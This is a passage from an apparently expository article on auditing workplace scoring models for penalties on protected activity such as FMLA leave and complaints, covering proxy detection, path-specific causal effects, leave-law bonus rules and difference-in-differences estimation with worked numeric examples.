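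Sharma tested the method on 10,000 artificial records, 20 percent of which belonged to members of a group, so the threshold T was 82.6 percent. He built three proxies. Membership rose steadily with the first, jumped in a narrow middle range of the second, and was concentrated in a value of the third that only 1 percent of people had. When he set B to 40, the test measured concentrations of 89, 86 and 85 percent. The ordinary correlations were 0.62, 0.02 and 0.18, so a screen based on correlation would have missed the second proxy and probably the third. The test is weaker near its threshold. Features built with a B of exactly 19 averaged between 74 and 81 percent, so the test would often have missed them.

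He also ran it on the census data that Weerts and colleagues had used. It identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female. It also flagged several countries of birth, including Japan, as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Only 58 percent of the people born in Japan were in that group, but this exceeded the threshold, which was 38 percent because the group made up just 3 percent of the data.

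### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Deleting a proxy also deletes any useful information it carries. Sharma's example is the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but can reveal age. A lender could instead cap the value so that very long histories no longer stand out.

His general method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction for each person from the other inputs. The lender adds the correction to the proxy and uses the result instead of the original. Training minimizes the sum of the highest concentration of the protected group in any region and a penalty for large corrections. A smaller penalty hides the group better but usually preserves less of the useful information. The adjuster needs data on the protected group during training but not when the lender scores a new applicant.

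Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Education counted as a proxy for the category "some other race" only after he lowered B to 3. About 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma were in that category, compared with 12 percent overall. Removing education reduced how often the model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner, from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. One adjusted version of the feature reduced that 29 percent share to 16 percent and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Adding enough random noise to reduce the share to 20 percent eliminated the benefit of keeping the feature.

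But the adjustment does not remove the information from the model. Suppose someone's longest gap is 25 days and the adjuster subtracts 10. The model receives 15, along with the other inputs the adjuster used to calculate the 10. A flexible enough model could learn to work out the 10 from those inputs and add it back. The adjusted feature may therefore pass the test on its own while the model still penalizes leave.

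### Inputs that reveal the activity only together

Sharma acknowledges that several features can each fall below the threshold and still reveal the group jointly. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance at the school nor the year of graduation alone reveals a graduate's sex, but together they can.

The same thing can happen with leave. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employees are on leave this month. Of the other 950, half work from home and never use an office badge, and half work on site and never log in remotely. The people on leave do neither. A model receives two fields, one for badge use and one for remote log-ins:

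| Record this month | People | On leave | Share on leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge use | 525 | 50 | 9.5% |
| No remote log-in | 525 | 50 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Each field has a B of 2, far below 19, so each passes Sharma's test, but together they identify everyone on leave without error.

The obvious remedy is to test combinations of inputs, but a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless combinations would produce about 250 false alarms among the pairs alone, so an auditor would have to confirm any suspicious combination on new data.

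Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the protected fact from a set of inputs and measuring how well it does. This model should be the same type as the audited one, since a simple formula might miss a combination of inputs that a neural network would find. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, apply this measure to all the inputs together. They altered seven datasets by changing the strength of the proxies, removing members of a disadvantaged group, and relabeling some of that group's good outcomes as bad. They found that proxies combined with biased labels could do far more harm than having too few members of the group in the data. A promotion model trained on retaliatory decisions has both proxies and biased labels if its inputs reveal who complained.

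Predicting the activity from all the inputs shows whether the model could be using a combined proxy, but not whether it is. Datta and colleagues' method can find the combination in use. They trained a decision tree to predict income from census data without marital status and found that it relied on a closely related field, a person's relationship to the head of the household. When they removed that field and retrained the tree, it used a combination of age, sex and capital losses as a new proxy for marital status. To repair a tree, they replace the calculation that acts as the proxy with a constant and leave most of the rest unchanged. However, their software handles only fairly simple models, and it can miss a proxy spread across many separate calculations that each have little influence.

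Combined proxies are also why deleting a suspicious input often achieves little. When the Federal Reserve's economists removed characteristics from their credit model one at a time, most groups' average scores moved by a point or less on a 100-point scale. The remaining characteristics were so correlated with the missing one that they could largely replace it. The main exception was the average age of a person's accounts. Among people with clean credit files, removing it raised the average score of those under 30 by 5.4 points.

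### Predicting union activity at Whole Foods

Employers sometimes combine weak signals on purpose. The grocery chain Whole Foods tracked possible unionization using measures such as employee loyalty, racial identity and reported workplace safety violations, according to a 2026 report on "algorithmic unionbusting" by the privacy advocacy group EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights. Press reports in 2020 described the system as a map that ranked stores by their risk of unionizing.

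None of these measures records union activity, and each may reveal little about it, but together they can reveal much more. Suppose 5 percent of stores have an organizing drive, and three warning signs are each three times as common in those stores as in others. A store with one sign has a 14 percent chance of a drive. If the signs are otherwise independent, a store with all three has a combined B of 27 and a 59 percent chance of a drive. A test with a threshold of B = 19 would clear each sign separately but flag the combined score. An auditor therefore has to test the risk score itself as well as the measures that go into it.

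Some of the measures are themselves sensitive. Racial identity is a protected status, and federal law forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting safety violations. So a record of one protected activity can be a proxy for another.

The system is also hard to audit because organizers often keep their plans secret. Without a reliable list of stores where people were organizing, nobody can calculate the base rate or B. The prediction might also be wrong. Tschantz notes that people can discriminate using a proxy they mistakenly believe is correlated with the protected fact. If low loyalty scores had nothing to do with organizing, no capacity test would identify them as a proxy. But an employer that cut hours at a store because it wrongly suspected a union drive would still be acting on its suspicion, much like the police department in *Heffernan*, which demoted an officer for political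 activity he had not engaged in.

### The objection that almost everything is a proxy

Tschantz warns that auditors can go "proxy fishing". Almost any two interesting facts about people are at least weakly correlated, and an auditor who searches enough subgroups will find a strong correlation by chance. A model with enough inputs can usually predict the protected activity to some extent. If that were enough to disqualify a model, employers could hardly use any.

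Sharma responds by requiring a minimum strength of evidence, B. He suggests choosing B by looking at features that regulators and lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. He also suggests using two values of B to sort features into low, medium and high risk. This makes the work manageable, but choosing B is still a policy decision, and past acceptance of a feature is weak evidence that it is harmless.

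Datta and colleagues answer the objection by requiring the association to run in both directions. A person's entire purchase history may predict pregnancy, but pregnancy does not predict the entire history, so the history is not a proxy. A calculation that picks out a few purchases typical of pregnancy could be. They also require a proxy to influence the model's output, which rules out inputs the model ignores. This requirement rules out fewer inputs when the learning method gives a little weight to every useful one, so Tschantz suggests that auditors examine the most influential inputs first.

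These limits screen out harmless coincidences, but they would also protect an employer that retaliated deliberately through a hidden rule against a single employee number, as in the earlier whistleblower example. If the target is one of 50 organizers among 1,000 employees, the rule's two-way association with organizing is below 0.02, and its influence on a typical score is close to zero. Sharma's test would find a share of 100 percent, but in a region of one person, which is far too few to rely on.

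Testing for proxies therefore requires some judgment, and Datta and colleagues leave the final decision on each proxy to a person. Using their program on a model that predicted students' grades, they found that short study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. They considered this use acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. An employer could similarly defend using the log-in gap because it also marks weeks in which the employee did no work. That makes the gap a mediator as well as a proxy, but it does not settle whether the employer may count those weeks against her. Weerts and colleagues offer their own tests for finding "red flags" and warn against treating a clean result as a certificate of nondiscrimination.

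## Separating the routes by which protected activity affects a score

In the layoff example, taking leave lowers a worker's score because she works fewer days and because her manager resents the leave. An employer might argue that it is allowed to count the missed output and that only the effect of the manager's resentment is a penalty. To test that argument, an auditor has to work out how many points the worker lost by each route.

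### Total, direct and indirect effects

Some notation makes the definitions exact. M(1) is the output a worker logs if she takes leave, and M(0) is what she logs if she doesn't. R(1) and R(0) are her manager's ratings in the same two cases. S(a, m, r) is the score for leave record a (1 for leave, 0 for none), logged output m and rating r. The total effect of leave is:

S(1, M(1), R(1)) − S(0, M(0), R(0))

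For the worker with a daily output of 1.0, this is 5.1 − 7.0 = −1.9.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe two ways of dividing a total effect. The natural direct effect changes the activity but keeps output and rating at the values they would have had without it. Here the effect is S(1, M(0), R(0)) − S(0, M(0), R(0)), which is zero because the formula ignores the leave record. A flip test also changes only the activity, but it keeps the other inputs at their recorded values. The natural indirect effect leaves the record at "no leave" but changes output and rating as if she had taken leave, so it is S(0, M(1), R(1)) − S(0, M(0), R(0)) = −1.9.

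The indirect effect still combines the missed days with the resentment. A path-specific effect separates them by letting leave act along chosen routes only. The score if leave reached the rating but not the logged output is:

S(0, M(0), R(1)) = 0.05 × 60 + 3.6 = 6.6

This is a nested counterfactual because it combines values from two different situations in a third. The same worker has the full quarter's output they would have logged without taking leave and the rating they would have received after taking it. The table shows all four combinations of output and rating.

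| What leave affects | Logged output | Rating | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 4 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Rating only | 60 | 3.6 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Logged output only | 30 | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Both | 30 | 3.6 | 5.1 | −1.9 |

The mixed cases often have a counterpart in real life. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of smoking, which exposes people to both nicotine and smoke, whereas a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine. Similarly, a worker who asks for leave and then cancels it may provoke her manager without missing a day, while one who takes a long vacation misses the days but may not provoke him.

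*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) gives a rule for writing the nested counterfactual in larger graphs. The procedure starts with the arrows leading into the score. If an arrow is not on a chosen route, the quantity it comes from takes its no-leave value. If it is on one, the procedure is repeated for the arrows leading into that quantity, until it reaches leave itself. The manager might, for example, also look at logged output when he rates people. Measuring the effect of his resentment alone would then require the rating he would give if he knew about the leave but saw a full quarter's output.

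### When the parts do not add up

In the layoff formula, the drops of 1.5 and 0.4 add up to the total of 1.9 because the formula adds its two inputs. Suppose the employer multiplies them instead:

score = 0.0125 × logged output × rating

The same worker now scores 0.0125 × 60 × 4 = 3.0 without leave and 0.0125 × 30 × 3.6 = 1.35 with it, a drop of 1.65. She would lose 1.5 points if leave affected only her output and 0.3 if it affected only her rating. These two losses add up to 1.8, which is 0.15 more than the actual drop.

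The discrepancy arises because the lower rating reduces the output score by 10 percent. Ten percent of 3.0 is 0.3, but once the missed days have halved the score to 1.5, it is 0.15. The manager's resentment therefore lowered her score by either 0.3 or 0.15 points, depending on whether the auditor counts it before or after the missed days. Nabi and Shpitser define direct and indirect effects so that they always add up to the total effect, but their definition fixes one of the two orders by measuring one effect from the no-leave case and the other from the leave case. Another solution is to average over the possible orders, which gives 1.425 points for the missed days and 0.225 for the resentment. This average, called the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention, but the facts of the worker's case don't make it the true division.

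The same problem arises for decisions even when the effects on the score are additive. Under the original formula, the worker with a daily output of 1.5 would score 8.5 without leave. She would keep her job if leave affected only her rating (8.1) or only her output (6.25), but she loses it when leave affects both (5.85). Adding the manager's resentment, which lowers her rating, to the no-leave case therefore doesn't change the decision, but removing it from what actually happened would save her job. A certificate that a manager's hostility changed no layoff decisions therefore has to specify the starting point. For someone who has already lost her job, the natural starting point is what happened.

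### Repairing the layoff formula

The employer can remove the effect of the missed days by dividing output by days worked:

score = 3 × (logged output ÷ days worked) + rating

Anyone who works the full 60 days gets the same score as before. The worker with a daily output of 1.0 now scores 6.6 after taking leave and keeps her job. But a colleague with a daily output of 0.75 who takes leave falls from 6.25 to 5.85, below the cutoff of 6, because the manager still lowers her rating. Under the old formula, taking leave led to job loss for anyone whose daily output was at least 0.67 but less than 1.6. The new formula lowers that upper limit to 0.8.

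The repair works only if leave does not change daily output. If people need a week to catch up when they return, the average for the days they worked will be too low. Someone away for the whole quarter has no average, so the employer needs another rule, such as using her average from the previous quarter.

Shorter records are also less reliable. Suppose the daily output of the worker who averages 0.75 varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With an honest rating of 4, she keeps her job if her recorded average is at least 0.67. Her average would fall below that by chance about 10 percent of the time over 60 days, and about 18 percent of the time over 30 days. Leave therefore nearly doubles her risk of dismissal, even though the formula divides by days worked and the manager is fair.

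The employer could remove the effect on the rating by using a rating from before the manager knew about the leave. It could instead add 0.4 points for everyone who took leave, which would put the worker with a daily output of 0.75 back at 6.25. But the formula would then use the leave record directly, and changing her record from yes to no would lower her score to 5.85. The repaired formula would therefore fail a flip test that the original passes, and an auditor who insists on invariance would reject it even though it no longer penalizes her.

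### When one quantity carries two kinds of effect

Path-specific effects are harder to measure when a permitted route and a forbidden route pass through the same quantity. Suppose the employer may count low output in the score but may not let output missed through leave lower the manager's rating. The manager looks at logged output when rating workers. To isolate the permitted effect, the auditor needs each worker's output with leave for the score and her output without leave for the rating, but nobody can observe both for the same worker.

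Avin and colleagues call such a quantity a "recanting witness", because it has to behave as if the activity happened along one route and as if it didn't along another. They prove that even perfect experiments cannot then determine the effect, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Their proof constructs two models that agree on the result of every experiment but disagree about the combination of outcomes for each individual. The same numbers work for leave. Suppose a workforce consists of three equally common types of people, and there are two possible accounts of how leave changes their output:

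| Type | Account A: without leave → with leave | Account B: without leave → with leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low → high | high → high |
| 2 | high → low | high → low |
| 3 | high → low | low → low |

Under both accounts, two-thirds of people would have high output if they did not take leave, and one-third would if they did. An experiment that assigned leave at random would find these shares either way.

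Suppose the manager gives a high rating to anyone with high output, and people keep their jobs only if both output and rating are high. Without leave, two-thirds keep their jobs. To find the permitted effect, the auditor combines the output each person would have with leave and the rating the manager would have given them without it. Under account A, nobody has both high output and a high rating, so the permitted effect is a drop of 67 percentage points in the share who keep their jobs. Under account B, type 1 still has both, so the drop is 33 points.

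Account A is odd because leave raises some people's output. An auditor willing to assume that this never happens can rule out Account A, and in this example that leaves 33 points as the only possible answer. With more than two levels of output, the assumption usually narrows the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. Linear models are another exception, as Avin and colleagues note, because the average effect along a route is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

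One example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Researchers can work out how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as many painkillers as they would have taken without AZT. They cannot work out the same effect for antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly.

If there are no hidden common causes, every path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows starting at the activity. An auditor can therefore separate the manager's reaction to the leave from everything that follows from lower output, but she generally cannot divide the second part any further.

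When data cannot determine the effect of a forbidden route, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring a larger group of routes that includes it, such as all routes through logged output. This is a safe substitute only if all the effects in the group have the same sign, since a permitted gain could otherwise cancel out a forbidden loss. Researchers can also sometimes calculate a range for the effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes measurable. They call this "redefining success", because the influences those arrows represent still exist in the real world.

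### Removing a forbidden effect from a trained model

In the layoff example, the employer knows that resentment lowers the score by 0.4 points. A model trained on past records has to estimate such effects, and researchers have proposed several ways to remove the forbidden ones.

Nabi and Shpitser fit the model to the data as closely as possible while requiring the forbidden effect to stay within a narrow range around zero. They call the result a model of a "fair world". However, a new employee's records still come from the real world, where managers resent leave. Their method therefore ignores her actual rating and averages over the ratings that the fair-world model predicts for people with the same background.

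Suppose honest ratings average 4 but vary from person to person, and the fair-world model removes the 0.4 penalty from ratings. Leave-takers with recorded ratings of 4.4 and 3.2 would both count as a 4. The model would also ignore the individual ratings of employees who took no leave. Removing the penalty this way discards much of what the manager knew about people's work.

Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, corrects each person's records instead:

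1. Estimate how the activity changes each quantity on a forbidden route.
2. Work out the part of the person's own value that neither the activity nor her background explains.
3. Recompute the value without the forbidden effect, keeping that personal part.
4. Make the prediction from the corrected values.

A leave-taker with a recorded rating of 4.4 would then count as a 4.8, and one with a 3.2 as a 3.6.

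This suits retaliation law better because it estimates what would have happened to a particular person. But if the first step misses part of the effect of leave, the model treats that part as a personal trait and keeps it. To prevent this, Chiappa penalizes the model in training if the estimated personal traits differ between the two groups. She developed this method for sex, which is not the result of an earlier illness. Leave-takers, however, may have been performing worse before their leave because they were ill. If the background data omit the illness, forcing the groups to look alike would correct for the illness as well as the leave.

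Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive a formula for the smallest change to a model's predictions, measured by the average squared change, that makes the average forbidden effect zero:

new prediction = old prediction − effect × D ÷ average of D²

D measures how much the average effect changes when one person's prediction changes. In the simplest case, a share p of employees take leave, leave is unrelated to their other characteristics, and the employer wants to remove its total effect. D is then 1/p for people who took leave and −1/(1 − p) for everyone else. If 5 percent take leave and taking it lowers their predictions by 0.4, the formula raises the leave-takers' predictions by 0.38 and lowers everyone else's by 0.02. This closes the gap and leaves the overall average unchanged.

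The results are less appealing when some groups take leave more often than others. Suppose 20 percent of employees are parents of young children and 40 percent of these parents take leave, compared with 2 percent of other employees. Leave lowers the prediction by 0.4 for everyone who takes it. The formula changes predictions most where leave is rare, because D is largest there. It raises the predictions of leave-takers without young children by 0.48 but those of leave-taking parents by only about 0.02. The average effect of leave across the workforce is then exactly zero, but those parents still score 0.36 lower than they would if their records showed no leave, and the other leave-takers score 0.09 higher.

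A certificate based on that average would be accurate but would not help a parent who lost her job. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint is also an average, so it could have the same problem. An employer that uses either method should at least require the effect to be zero within each group, and preferably for each person.

All these methods restrict forbidden routes, but none limits how large an effect a permitted route may carry. A model could satisfy them and still exaggerate the permitted effect, for example by taking off twice as many points for low output as the output justifies. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, require the effect on the prediction along each permitted route to match the effect on the real outcome along that route. They tested this requirement on records of Florida defendants and COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending.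 The effect of race through criminal history and the seriousness of the charge was about 5.1 percentage points for actual reoffending and 7.7 for the tool's predictions, although the margins of error overlapped slightly. Checking only the direct effect would not have revealed this difference.

Matching the real outcome makes sense if that outcome is something like reoffending or next year's sales. It is less useful for a promotion model whose "real outcome" is managers' past decisions. If those managers gave too much weight to output lost during leave, requiring the model to match their decisions would preserve their mistake.

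### What closing a route costs in accuracy

Nabi and Shpitser also used the Florida records, and treated the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as forbidden. Their model was right 67.8 percent of the time without a constraint on that effect and 66.4 percent with one. Removing race from the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0 percent.

Chiappa compared her method with Nabi and Shpitser's on census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 without letting sex affect the prediction directly or through marital status. The unconstrained model was 82.7 percent accurate. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.4 percent accurate, and still only 73.8 percent when she set the limit too loosely to have any effect. Nearly all of the lost accuracy therefore came from averaging away people's individual records rather than from removing the forbidden effects.

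Her own method reached about 78 percent accuracy at the setting she considered fair. She chose that setting by judging that charts of the personal parts looked similar for men and women. With the strongest penalty she tried, accuracy fell to 73.4 percent, the same as the rival method's. On a smaller set of German credit records, removing the forbidden effects left accuracy unchanged at 76.0 percent.

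Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy is lost by closing each route. They train one model for every combination of closed routes and compare the errors. The loss from closing a route depends on which others are already closed, so they average it over all the orders, as with the Shapley values above. In census data on salaries, closing the indirect routes from sex to salary, such as education and type of work, reduced accuracy the most. Closing the direct route narrowed the pay gap most for each unit of accuracy lost. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when fairness means removing causal effects.

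That conclusion depends on what the model predicts. In Nabi and Benkeser's formula, the average squared change in the predictions is the square of the forbidden effect divided by the average of D². If the activity has no effect on the outcome, the best model has no effect to remove, and its predictions do not change. Suppose an employer wants to predict next quarter's output, and last quarter's leave does not affect it. The worker who produces 1.5 units a day will log 90 units next quarter, although she logged only 45 in the quarter she took leave. Dividing by days worked predicts this correctly and the original total does not, so closing the route makes the employer's formula more accurate.

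If the model instead predicts the past decisions of managers who punished people for taking leave, removing the penalty will reduce its measured accuracy. An employer should not present that loss as a business cost, because the model has only become worse at predicting retaliation.

### Who decides which routes are forbidden

None of these methods can determine which effects are wrong. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue". A strength test that fewer women pass may be reasonable for construction work but not for accounting. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), a follow-up to their work, likewise leaves the choice to context and ethics.

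Researchers do not fully agree even about a standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than men, partly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa says this effect is not unfair as far as the college is concerned. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, say only that it "might be deemed acceptable", and leave setting such standards to lawyers, policymakers and other experts.

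*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* leaves it to social consensus and legal requirements to settle which routes are permitted. It borrows the idea of "business necessity" from disparate-impact law, which lets an employer justify a practice that the job requires. In its Florida example, an imaginary court makes the choice, which the paper acknowledges is arbitrary. Disparate-impact law does not cover most protected activities, so an employer has to look to the statute that protects the activity.

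The choice also depends on where the causal graph ends. Nabi and Shpitser quote a court that described the test for discrimination as whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They translate this into a natural direct effect. In the layoff example, leave has no direct effect on the score, but it has a direct effect of −0.4 on the manager's rating. An employer that treats the score as its only decision can describe the manager's hostility as an indirect effect and argue that indirect effects are permitted. An auditor should therefore check both the score and each human judgment that goes into it.

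### The bonus rule in leave law

A statute may not give a single answer for each route, as leave law shows. The negative-factor rule bars employers from counting FMLA leave against people. But a separate regulation, 29 CFR 825.215(c)(2), covers bonuses for reaching a specified goal, such as hours worked, products sold or perfect attendance. An employer may refuse such a bonus to someone who missed the goal because of FMLA leave, unless it pays the bonus to people on equivalent leave for other reasons (eCFR, *Equivalent position*).

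Suppose an employer pays a bonus to anyone who logs 50 units in a quarter. The worker with a daily output of 1.0 would have logged 60 but logs 30 because of her leave. The employer may withhold the bonus if it would also withhold it from someone on an equivalent vacation. If it uses the same 30 units to select her for a layoff, it risks violating the negative-factor rule. In both cases, leave lowers her output through missed days, so whether the law permits a route depends on the decision it leads to.

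The bonus rule also changes the counterfactual from the same worker at her desk to a worker who was away for another reason. McCann and Townsend (2019), in *When Can Employers Prorate Bonus Payments Around FMLA Leave?*, therefore advise employers to treat FMLA and other absences the same for goal-based bonuses. In the layoff formula, a worker with a daily output of 1.0 who spends 30 days on vacation logs 30 units and gets an honest rating of 4, so she scores 5.5. After 30 days of FMLA leave, she scores 5.1. The 0.4-point difference is due entirely to resentment, because both absences reduce her output by the same amount.

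This comparison is much easier to make than one based on a nested counterfactual, but it answers a narrower question. Some Meta employees reported that their scores fell after vacations as well as protected leave. If Meta had used those scores to award goal-based bonuses, treating the two absences equally would have helped its defense. Equal treatment is a much weaker defense for a layoff, since the negative-factor rule bars an employer from punishing protected leave even if it punishes vacations too.

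The same regulation also covers qualifications. If a pilot falls short of a minimum number of flying hours because of leave, the employer must give her a reasonable opportunity to make them up when she returns. A model that scores recent flying hours would therefore need to disregard the shortfall until she has had that opportunity.

An employer that computes one productivity score for every purpose cannot follow all these rules. It needs one score for goal-based bonuses, which may include the missed output, and another for layoffs and promotions, which must exclude it. It also has to keep the bonus score from affecting the other score. If a promotion model uses last year's bonus as an input, the lawful loss of a bonus can become an unlawful disadvantage in promotion.

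Some payments combine the two kinds of effect. Suppose an annual payment depends partly on a sales goal and partly on a rating by a manager who sees total sales. The employer may count sales missed through leave against the employee when applying the goal, but the bonus rule does not clearly let those missed sales lower the rating. Total sales are then a recanting witness, and the auditor may be unable to separate the two effects afterwards. The employer can avoid the problem by showing managers sales per day worked instead of total sales.

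## What can be learned from records when the causes are uncertain

In the layoff example, equations give the output and rating each worker would have had without leave. Real employers have only records of what happened, so an auditor has to estimate those values.

An auditor has less to estimate when a model makes the decision than when a person does. She can rerun the model exactly, so the only uncertain step is how the protected activity changed the inputs. To do this, she needs the version of the model that the employer used at the time. If a manager made the final choice, the rerun reproduces only the model's score.

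Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. In the original layoff formula, the fastest worker scored 5.85 after her leave, just below the cutoff of 6. Suppose the auditor knows only that the manager's resentment lowered her rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Without it she would have scored between 6.05 and 6.45, so the resentment cost her the job at any value in that range.

### Why people who complain may already be different

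Even a rough estimate is hard to get if something else, called a confounder, affects both the activity and the inputs. Harassment, for example, can lead people to complain and can also damage their careers directly.

*The Scarring Effects of Workplace Sexual Harassment* (Chikhale, Duncombe and Larsen, 2025) linked Danish workplace surveys to earnings records. Workers who reported harassment earned 17 percent less on average than other workers, but they were younger and less likely to have a college degree. By comparing changes in earnings over time, the paper estimated a loss of about 6 percent after the harassment, and twice that for people who changed employers. These workers had reported the harassment in a survey, but not necessarily to their employer. An auditor who compared people who complained of harassment with everyone else could therefore mistake the effect of the harassment itself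 for retaliation.

Low ratings can also lead to a complaint, the reverse of the order the auditor assumes. A worker whose ratings are falling may complain because she thinks they are unfair or, as Justice Kennedy feared in *Nassar*, to protect herself from dismissal.

Both problems affect studies of whistleblowers. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue over fraud against the government. They compared whistleblowers with people in similar positions at the same firm and found that the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower one, five and ten years after filing. The income data they describe are medians for the neighborhoods where people lived. Matching on employer and position does not show whether a whistleblower's ratings were already falling.

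An auditor should count from the first day the employer could have known about the protected activity, rather than from the date of the lawsuit. More than a third of the employees said in their lawsuits that the firm had already fired them. The lawsuit could not have caused a firing that came before it, but an earlier report to a supervisor could have.

### An adjustment that hides the penalty

The usual remedy for confounding is to compare people who are alike in other respects, such as job, tenure and past performance. The comparison becomes biased if the auditor adjusts for something the protected activity has already changed.

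In one example, 200 workers complained and 200 did not, and the two groups were alike beforehand. The manager then gave low ratings to 120 of those who complained but only 40 of the others. The employer's model uses the rating but not the complaint.

| Rating after the complaint | Lost their jobs, complained | Lost their jobs, did not complain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 120 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
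| High | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| All | 68 of 200 (34%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

Complaining raised the risk of dismissal by 16 percentage points. But among workers with the same rating, complaining made no difference, so an auditor who adjusts for the rating will report no penalty. A flip test misses the penalty too, because it also holds the rating fixed.

Adjusting for ratings can even make a penalty look like a benefit. Careless workers may get low ratings and also be more likely to lose their jobs for other reasons. If a manager also marks down careful workers for complaining, many low-rated complainers would be careful, while most other low-rated workers would be careless. The low-rated complainers would then keep their jobs more often than the other low-rated workers.

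An auditor makes the same mistake if she studies only people still on the payroll, because a complaint may have driven some workers out. Chikhale and colleagues avoided this by keeping people in the data during periods when they earned nothing. The safest rule is to adjust only for facts the employer recorded before the protected activity, such as a rating from the previous year.

### Comparing ratings before and after a complaint

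Because an activity has a date, an auditor can compare how ratings changed for people who complained and for similar people who did not. This design is called difference-in-differences. If the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.4 among those who complained and from 3.9 to 3.8 among the others, the estimate is:

effect of complaining = (3.4 − 3.8) − (3.8 − 3.9) = −0.3

The first subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, such as skill. The second removes changes that affected everyone, such as a stricter rating policy. The auditor can then add 0.3 to each complainer's rating and rerun the model.

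The estimate is correct only if, without the complaints, the complainers' average rating would also have fallen by 0.1. This is the parallel trends assumption. It allows people who complain to have lower ratings than others, as long as the gap would have stayed the same size. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) makes this point in general terms. The auditor can check whether the two groups' ratings moved together in earlier quarters, but nobody can observe how the complainers' ratings would have changed if they had not complained.

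The estimate also depends on the activity having had no effect before its recorded date. Chikhale and colleagues plausibly assume that workers do not anticipate harassment. But workers often plan a complaint for months, and the manager may hear about it. If he lowers the "before" rating in response, the estimate will be too small.

The result is also only an average, so it doesn't show how many decisions changed. In a formula that adds the rating to other inputs, an average loss of 0.3 rating points lowers the score by an average of 0.3 points. A worker who would have scored 6.5 stayed above the cutoff if everyone who complained lost 0.3 points, but she might have lost her job if one in five lost 1.5 points and the others lost nothing.

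### A dip before the complaint

People's earnings often fall shortly before they enter a job training program, a pattern economists call "Ashenfelter's dip." Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, explains how the dip breaks the parallel trends assumption. If the fall is temporary, earnings would recover even without the training, and a before-and-after comparison would count that recovery as an effect of the training.

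For complaints, the same error can hide a penalty. Some workers who usually get a 4.0 might complain after an unusually bad rating of 3.5. Without the complaint they would have returned to 4.0, but the manager takes off 0.4 in retaliation, so they get 3.6. Their colleagues stay at 4.0 throughout. Comparing the change in each group's ratings makes complaining appear to raise ratings by 0.1, when it actually lowered them by 0.4.

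If the bad rating was instead part of a lasting decline, the error is in the opposite direction. Ratings that fell from 4.0 to 3.8 to 3.6 before a complaint might have fallen to 3.4 without it, but the comparison would count that last drop as an effect of the complaint.

The auditor could use an earlier quarter as the starting point. This gives the right answer for the temporary dip, since 3.6 − 4.0 = −0.4. For the lasting decline it makes the error worse, because she would attribute more of the fall to the complaint. She therefore has to find out why ratings fell, for example by checking whether the worker changed teams or fell ill, or whether the manager already knew a complaint was coming.

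Comparing people who had the same rating just before the complaint does not always solve the problem. Two workers may both have received a 3.5 when one usually gets a 4.0 and the other usually gets a 3.5. Only the first worker's rating is likely to rise afterward. If most people who complain are like the first worker, that rise will hide part of the penalty even in the matched comparison.

Zhang proposes matching people on both their recent results and their long-term histories. Temporary shocks fade while lasting traits keep affecting the record, so people with similar long histories probably have similar traits. Zhang applied this method to American family planning programs, which were more likely to start in counties where fertility had recently been high. The estimated reductions in fertility were larger than those from difference-in-differences, and the gap grew over time. But the method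 needs long histories, and an employer that rates people once a year may have only three or four ratings for each worker, though it may have years of weekly output figures.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

When the assumptions needed for a single estimate of the effect are too doubtful, the auditor can report every value that fits the data and the assumptions she is willing to make. This is called partial identification.

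Suppose 100 of an employer's 1,000 workers complained, and 30 of them got low ratings. Of the 900 who did not complain, 180 got low ratings. To find the share who would get low ratings if everyone complained, the auditor can count the 30, but she knows nothing about how the other 900 would have fared. The share could be anywhere from 3 to 93 percent. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, give the general formula, which in this case is:

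P(complained, low) ≤ P(low if everyone complained) ≤ P(complained, low) + P(did not complain)

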